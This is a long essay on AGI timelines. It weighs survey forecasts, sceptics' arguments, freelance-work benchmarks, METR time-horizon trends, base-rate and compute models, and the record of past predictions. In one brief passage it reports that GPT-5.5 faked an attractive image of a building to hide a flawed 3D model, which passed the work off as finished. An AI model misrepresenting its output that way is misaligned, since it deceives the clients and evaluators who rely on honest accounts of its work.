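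Full automation of labour is still unlikely within twenty years by this standard. The 2024 answers moved the date for a 50% chance from 2116 to 2098, which is still far too late to change that. This is also the only question on which a survey supports the White House's original "very unlikely" for 2036, since the 2023 respondents did not expect a 10% chance until 2037. But the question covers surgeons and plumbers as well as accountants, and the White House was writing about cognitive work.

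For cognitive work, the closest match is LEAP, whose experts' forecast for AGI by 2046 is on the borderline of "unlikely". They give AGI less than a 20% chance within the White House's own forecast period, which supports "unlikely" but probably not "very unlikely". LEAP's definition is also stricter, since AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation, at a limited cost and in the judgement of most of the panel. A machine that only matched people, at any price, would meet the White House definition and should arrive sooner. On the survey evidence, a planner in late 2026 can still call full automation of labour unlikely within twenty years, but has no good basis for saying the same of broadly human-level AI.

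## Reasons given for expecting more than twenty years, and the replies

Survey respondents mostly give dates without reasons. LEAP's experts see about a two-in-three chance that AGI will not exist by 2046, and people who share that view give several reasons for it. Some doubt that machines will be able to do the work, while others doubt only that the economy will change quickly once machines can.

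Ege Erdil, one of the best-known advocates of long timelines, worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning jobs that people can do entirely by computer. That puts the even-odds date around 2045, so even Erdil would not have called broadly human-level AI unlikely within twenty years.

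*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* put Erdil's median date for American growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060, ten to fifteen years after the date for remote work. Erdil still expects a large effect eventually. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Mechanize, predicted an economy that doubles every year or two, which means annual growth of 40% to 100%.

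Erdil also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks more than a century may remain. In his work on the question, Nordhaus looks for signs in economic data that growth is about to explode. A person could expect explosive growth to take a century and still expect machines to match people at cognitive work within twenty years, so Nordhaus's view is doubtful evidence against machines reaching that level by then.

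Few forecasters have become more sceptical lately. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the published forecasts of Erdil, Besiroglu and about a dozen others. During 2025, several of them changed to later dates and only one to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who changed a forecast chose an earlier date.

### Something missing from current methods

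Many sceptics think current systems lack some ability that more data and computing power will not supply. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules of logic. Both arguments are objections to a method and do not depend on a particular date.

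The statistic quoted most often in support comes from AAAI (2025), a report by 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the accompanying survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question did not cover timing, so the result does not show that three-quarters of AI researchers expect a long wait. Someone who thinks scaling will fail may still expect a new method to succeed by 2035, just as some respondents to the Cybernews poll thought AGI needed a breakthrough but still gave it an early date.

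The 76% also comes from fewer people than the survey's 475 respondents, because they chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. Some 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality* and 31% on embodied AI, which covers robots. If AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the topic to choose it. Of all respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They answered no later than early 2025, so "current approaches" meant the methods of that time.

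The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel saw in those methods. The systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, had no structured memory of particular events, and could not learn continuously. Continuous learning matters a great deal at work, because a new employee improves over months by making mistakes and remembering them, whereas a model normally stops learning when its training ends. The model can keep notes, but it starts each task with the same underlying abilities.

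Events have weakened this argument but not refuted it. In October 2025, many in the industry believed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would not do significant jobs until someone solved continual learning or made another major improvement in design. Within two months, programmers were handing entire projects to Claude Opus 4.5. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles that would explain the change. The best available explanation was that more data and computing had made errors rare enough for long chains of steps to succeed.

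Sceptics also argue that AI lacks original insight, but this claim has become harder to defend. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing, and AI has also produced important new results in mathematics. The claim that models learn inefficiently has held up better. Wiblin still considers them much weaker than people at learning from few examples and at handling situations very unlike their training.

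If a necessary idea is missing, nobody can say whether finding it will take five years or fifty. For cognitive work, this is therefore the strongest argument for expecting a wait of more than twenty years. But it shows that arrival within twenty years is unlikely only if there is also a reason to think the idea will be hard to find, and the AAAI survey does not provide one.

### Long and untidy work

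A second group of sceptics accepts the test results but doubts that they are strong evidence about real jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why tests can mislead. Test designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, with no comparison to people. Tests often use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the test.

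Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems in *Remote Labor Index*, which collects 240 freelance projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Most were paid jobs from online platforms. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the work, and a human professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours.

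An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the whole product. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as being at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all the AI work, missing pieces in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and simple data graphics.

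About eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success, meaning passes divided by failures, had risen about 27-fold in a little over a year. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 90% in the second half of 2027. This extrapolation is crude, and the remaining projects may be harder in new ways. Even so, the rise to 41.3% weakens any argument that used the 2.5% as evidence that remote work was decades from automation.

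The index leaves out some of the messiest work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. They acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at the excluded work.

Epoch AI ran a test closer to an ordinary job, in which models attempted its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two results are consistent, because an article that meets two-thirds of an editor's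 requirements is usually not publishable.

Running a business is messier still. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put one AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin reports that the café's AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but sometimes forgot to order food, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AIs managed badly. Wiblin faults the shop's AI for giving almost no thought to long-term strategy.

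One reason to expect such work to lag is that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can check each attempt, as it can with code or mathematics. It is harder for work like managing a café, where the manager may learn only months later that a decision was bad, or may never find out.

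AI judges don't yet solve the problem. The Remote Labor Index tried using them in place of people, and they gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. The Decoder reports one case in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, a kind of task current agents do badly.

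This is also a reason to be cautious about GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified professional tasks in 44 occupations. In September 2025, human graders preferred the best models' work to experienced professionals' work about 40% of the time. By July 2026, the human answer beat Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but by then AI systems were grading the answers.

Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is improving faster at tidy work or at untidy work, and Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting. AI's lag at untidy work is a good reason to doubt that it will replace whole professions within two or three years. The lag has become a much weaker reason to expect human-level AI to take more than twenty years, because the Remote Labor Index has risen so quickly.

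### Robots and physical work

People find it easy to fold a shirt or walk across a cluttered room, and hard to play chess. For machines the reverse has tended to be true, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has shaped movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning only briefly. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a colleague who expects AGI much sooner discuss a modern version of the paradox, in which AI reasons well but struggles with agency and common sense.

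Robots also learn more slowly than software. A coding model can make thousands of attempts at once, while a robot arm is limited by how fast it can move and sometimes breaks things. Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation. AAAI asks whether simulated agents might be "doomed to succeed", because a simulation can omit difficulties that would make a real machine fail.

The newest results are better than many people expected. RoboDojo tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, including on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. This suggests that general ability carries over to movement more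 than Moravec's paradox would imply. But the robot was simulated, and 64.9% would still be far too low for a machine that handles patients or electrical wiring.

Even after a working robot has been developed, factories would need to build enormous numbers before robots could do most physical work. That delay affects adoption rather than capability.

The lag in robotics is a serious reason to expect full automation of labour to take more than twenty years. It is not a serious reason to expect the same of broadly human-level AI, unless intelligence depends on having a body. Some researchers think it does, because an agent that acts on the world can test what causes what, while one that only reads or watches learns which things occur together. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI takes this idea seriously, and 75% of those who answered its questions agreed that embodiment is important for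 the future of AI research. Yet the chapter concludes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots that match or outperform people.

### Chips, power and money

AI has improved partly because companies have used far more computing each year, but they cannot keep increasing it at the present rate. Wiblin says available computing is tripling each year. But the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up some of the difference by outbidding makers of phones, games consoles and ordinary computers for chips and memory. They are on course to use a huge fraction of the factories' output by 2030, and after that there will be little left to divert from other buyers.

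As a rough calculation, suppose that after 2030 the supply of chips grows by 20% a year and the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, its average over the past decade. If chips improve in step with the fall in cost, computing power would grow by about 70% a year (1.2 ÷ 0.7 = 1.71), tripling about every two years instead of every year. It would triple four times by 2030 and eight more times by 2046, reaching about 530,000 times today's level. On these assumptions, a shortage of chips delays broadly human-level AI beyond twenty years only if such AI needs more computing power than that and researchers find no way to make do with less. A shortage of electricity would also lengthen the time between triplings.

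Money could run out sooner. The largest technology companies are investing around $600 billion in AI in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that they will need about $600 billion in annual revenue to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If sales stopped growing, investors would probably cut back and progress would slow. But there was little sign of weak demand in July. The price of renting a chip model from 2022 had risen by 50% since December, although old chips normally get cheaper.

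Wiblin argued in January that AI might become uneconomic, because models seemed to need ever more computing to answer the same question. Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument by July, after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that models were doing longer tasks at about 3% of the cost of paying a person, and that this percentage was not rising.

Limited computing could also slow progress if AI begins to do AI research. Some people expect a rapid feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu do not find this plausible. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a laboratory that replaced its whole staff with AI might only double its pace. Wiblin thinks the speedup could also be tenfold or twentyfold, and that nobody knows which. Without the feedback loop, Wiblin sees a real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s, which is still about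 a decade before 2046.

### The last few per cent of reliability

A system that works 95% of the time can look nearly finished when most of the effort still lies ahead. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job only 37% of the time. To finish nine jobs out of ten, it needs to get each step right 99.9% of the time, which means making a tenth as many mistakes. To finish 99 out of 100, it has to cut its mistakes by another factor of ten.

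This simple model is too pessimistic in one way, because agents can notice errors and try again. But according to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin describes, an AI model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Extra attempts help only with the middle third, so an employer would still need people for the tasks that the AI model always fails.

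Self-driving cars are the usual precedent. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction. A competitor, Cruise, suspended its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several American cities, though only in areas it had prepared for. People still drive almost all American trucks, including the heavy ones that the White House economists considered most exposed in 2016.

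Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team at Tesla, was an effective advocate of the comparison. In October 2025, he said that AI agents did not yet work and would need about another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which slightly overstates the change, because an agent can transform programming, where a person or a test can catch its mistakes, long before anyone would trust it to work alone in a hospital.

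That difference limits the comparison with cars. A driverless car has to be safe before it can carry its first passenger, whereas an agent that drafts reports is useful as soon as checking its work takes less time than writing the report. Unreliable AI can therefore spread, earn money and improve in a way that unreliable driverless cars could not. The comparison applies better to the final stage, when AI has to match people across the full range of cognitive work, including work where mistakes are dangerous or hard to notice.

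Even the history of driverless cars points to a wait of less than twenty years. Google's project took about sixteen years to go from its start to hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. Agents that could finish substantial software projects on their own arrived at the end of 2025. If they also took sixteen years to become dependable across the rest of cognitive work, they would get there around 2041.

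## Forecasts calculated from base rates, computing power and capability trends

The comparison with driverless cars relies on a single precedent. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a broader set. Davidson defines AGI as broadly human-level AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and costs no more than the human would. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that it has not yet produced AGI. That person can still forecast from a base rate, meaning how often comparable efforts succeed.

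### Seventy years without success

The calculation treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such problems amounts to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance of AGI is then 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 after one failed year and 1/66 after the 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020. Over the 16 years to 2036, the chance is 20%. But the same rule implies that the field's founders had a 91% chance of achieving AGI within their first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

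Davidson therefore started with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, which makes the first-year chance 1/300. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n), so the chance of another failure is (299 + n)/(300 + n). For the year after that it is (300 + n)/(301 + n). If we multiply these fractions together for m years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

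Chance of no AGI in the next m years = (299 + n) / (299 + n + m)

Davidson counted 64 years of AI research without AGI and calculated a 4.2% chance that it would arrive in the next 16 years, by 2036. By 2026 the count is 70 years, and the same formula gives a chance of 20/389, or about 5%, that AGI will arrive in the following twenty years, by 2046.

Counting each calendar year as one trial leaves out how fast the field has grown, so a second version counts each 1% increase in total research effort to date as a trial. Davidson assumed that the calendar-year estimate suits a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, and that AI research grows by about 11% a year. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in the average field. The past 70 years count as 174 years and the next 20 as 50, which raises the estimated chance of human-level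 AI by 2046 to just under 10%.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing used to develop the largest AI system. In Davidson's central case, one doubling of total research effort is worth five doublings of computing. At 4.3% growth, research effort takes about 16 years to double, so each doubling of computing counts as a little over three years of ordinary growth in research effort. If the largest system's computing has tripled every year since 2020 and grows another 530,000-fold by 2046, as in the rough calculation on chip supply above, the formula gives about an 11% chance of broadly human-level AI by then.

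| What counts as a trial | Davidson's central estimate for 2036 | Same formula, 2027 to 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 5% |
| 1% more research effort | 8% | Just under 10% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 15% | About 11% |

Davidson's 15% is higher than the 11% mainly because half its weight is on a version that starts counting failures around 2000, when computing power comparable to that of a brain first became affordable. Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

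The 1/300 is the weakest input. It implies that a forecaster in 1956 should have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255. Davidson considered eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had eventually achieved, after a median of 75 years of work, and then allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. Davidson called all such arguments fairly weak and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. In the calendar-year version, that range gives a 2% to 11% chance of AGI by 2046.

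In this model, seventy years of failing to build human-level AI lower the annual chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370. A low forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the initial guess about how hard the problem is, rather than from the field's broken promises, which the White House's advisers emphasized in 2016.

The model also doesn't include how capable AI has become, so it would give the same 5% if the best system of 2026 could only play chess. Davidson listed this among the weaknesses and meant the result as a starting point that forecasters should adjust for other evidence.

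### Computing power and the brain

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had tried to calculate when transformative AI would become feasible, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and lowered that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. She then projected how much computing the richest developer could buy as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. Transformative AI becomes feasible in the year when that developer can afford the required computing.

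The computing requirement came from comparisons with biology. Davidson, who borrowed some of these comparisons, assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Thirty years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, would then take 10²⁴ calculations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems performed 10⁴¹ calculations over the course of evolution. If computing tripled every year, going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ would take about 36 years, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each comparison gets. Cotra gave most of the weight to comparisons between these extremes and forecast even odds by around 2050.

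In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objected to the whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and estimated a date of about 2010. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to around 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to bring about the larger change.

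Since then, the largest training runs have passed the 10²⁴ operations of a human upbringing without producing human-level AI, so the lowest comparison was too low. But Cotra also underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. The 2020 report assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computing every two to three years, while researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Budgets have also grown quickly. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run would reach $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

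Forecasters combine the two trends into effective compute, which is the amount of computing used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If computing triples in a year and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, effective compute grows about 8.5-fold a year. But forecasters can't derive a date from this growth rate without knowing how much effective compute human-level AI needs, which estimates based on biology did not settle.

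### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasters have therefore turned to measurements of what AI can do. The most influential of these are the time horizons published by METR, where Cotra now works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

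An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, neither figure measures how long an AI can work unattended, since agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times are also for someone new to the project, so an experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

METR (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on the starting date:

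| Period starts | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra already considered the prediction much too conservative.

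The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the test has too few tasks that such a model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the lengths of most long tasks are estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's own staff have warned people not to read much into the exact figure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

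The growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning tasks.

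The length of tasks AI can do can double steadily without its ability improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models went through that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so any trend that starts in 2023 makes progress look faster than it was. Progress did not slow afterwards, though. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling every three and a half months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the doubling time is five months.

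In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. If so, nobody can say whether AI as a whole is improving exponentially. Forecasters can manage without equal units if AI becomes able to do a particular job at a particular horizon, but they then have to know which horizon that is.

### Real tasks and the benchmark

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of people too small and biased, to support predictions about jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* helps to test this by estimating how often the company's agents finished real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

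Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The fit is crude because it uses only two points for each month. But 50 minutes is about a fourteenth of METR's 12-hour estimate from February, so Witkin is right that the benchmark greatly overstates the work AI can do unaided. The implied doubling time is still about five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. On these numbers, AI's performance on real research work trails its benchmark performance by around a year and a half.

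*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. It reports that the horizon for real work at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If high reliability on real work keeps falling behind that trend, a fixed delay of a year and a half is too optimistic.

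On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

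### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses these trends to predict the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A simple version of the forecast starts from METR's highest 80% horizon in May 2026, 3.1 hours. Suppose an Automated Coder has to complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, with the same reliability. The horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months each, that is 37 months, so the date is mid-2029. Other assumptions give other dates:

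| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |
| 3 working years | End of 2029 | Late 2032 | Early 2037 |
| 100 working years | Late 2031 | Late 2035 | Early 2042 |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, tripling the required horizon delays the forecast date by only about six months, while a slower doubling time delays it by years. Even if the milestone requires a horizon of a century of work and the horizon doubles only once a year, the trend reaches it before 2046. A sceptic who expects a later date has to argue that the trend will slow even more, or that no time horizon corresponds to the milestone. The AI Futures Project takes the second possibility seriously.

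Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) how their forecasts changed in April. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5, because new models had kept up the faster trend. The calculation also depends heavily on judgement, as when Kokotajlo reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

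*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the authors prefer, uses coding speed-up, or how many times faster engineers at those companies work with AI than without it. They assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, since a speed-up of one means no benefit. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

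Nobody knows the present speed-up precisely. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey. The same calculation gives a date of spring 2029 if the true figure in August was 1.2, and autumn 2027 if it was 4. Raising the doubling time from 5 months to 10, while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs, moves the date to early 2030.

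The three methods give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging, but some agreement was likely anyway because all three extrapolate the same few years of rapid growth. The revenue trend also cannot last. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year and passed $10 billion around the start of 2026. At that rate, it would exceed American GDP by about 2029.

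The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no pause or regulation to slow them:

| Forecaster | Median before April 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
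| Halstead | Not given | Not given | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Kokotajlo's range covers a little over three years and Lifland's covers 43, although the two forecasters use the same model and most of the same evidence. Lifland gives a 10% chance that automating even coding will take until after 2070, which makes sense only if the trends might stop.

So far, capability trends may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was helping Anthropic to build better AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Erdil and Besiroglu had suggested that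 replacing a laboratory's entire staff with AI might only double its pace, and Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace with people still in charge. Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Users of Anthropic's best internal model also estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that individuals' reports are not a reliable measure of the whole company's speed.

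An Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone than broadly human-level AI. An AI could reach it and still be poor at choosing research directions, negotiating a contract or managing a café. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for AI that matches or beats the best human specialists across nearly all cognitive work, which is stricter than broadly human-level AI. To get from the first milestone to the second, AI must improve at work that is hard to check, where it did worst in METR's newest tests.

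### Weighing base rates against trends

Forecasts based on base rates tend to predict a long wait because the calculation starts with low odds and leaves out every sign of progress short of success. Forecasters who extrapolate trends usually get earlier dates, since they assume that growth will continue and that the goal lies somewhere on the scale they are measuring. Exponential growth reaches any finite goal fairly soon, so this method can hardly produce a date as late as the next century.

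It makes more sense to use the base rate as a starting point, as Davidson suggests, than to average the two. Suppose the base rate gives a 10% chance of broadly human-level AI by 2046, or odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster then estimates how much more likely recent progress would be if such AI were going to arrive by 2046 than if it were not. If it is four times as likely, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, which is close to the 33% implied by LEAP's experts. If it is ten times as likely, the probability is 53%.

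The choice between four and ten depends mainly on how far success at coding carries over to other work. We would expect rapid progress at coding if human-level AI were near, but also if reinforcement learning worked well for code and badly for most other jobs. Someone who finds the second explanation plausible should choose a low ratio, and raise it if AI starts to improve as quickly at tasks that depend on judgement.

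## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1985 the most successful AI products were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to one narrow subject. In 2016 the White House predicted that machines would not reach the level Simon described within the next twenty years. For decades, the AI forecasts that people remembered as failures had mostly overestimated progress, as Simon's did. Since about 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated it.

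### Forecasts that came too early

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but so distant that few will remember to check it. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions closely resembled ones that had already failed.

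In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton had combined a forecast about reading scans, which software has become good at, with one about the whole occupation.

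AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, lists Hinton's forecast as missed. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, the only success was a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other three misses came from company leaders, including Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, which are not a representative sample, and it grades a forecast that comes true two months late the same as one that never does. Amodei's forecast was wrong for the industry but only slightly early for Anthropic. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

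This record made caution reasonable in 2016, but it was bound to look one-sided, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can only be proved wrong by being too early. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts gave even odds of its arrival by some time around 2040 to 2050, and it is too early to judge that forecast. A forecast of 2200 could not have been proved wrong in 2016 either, even if it was much too late.

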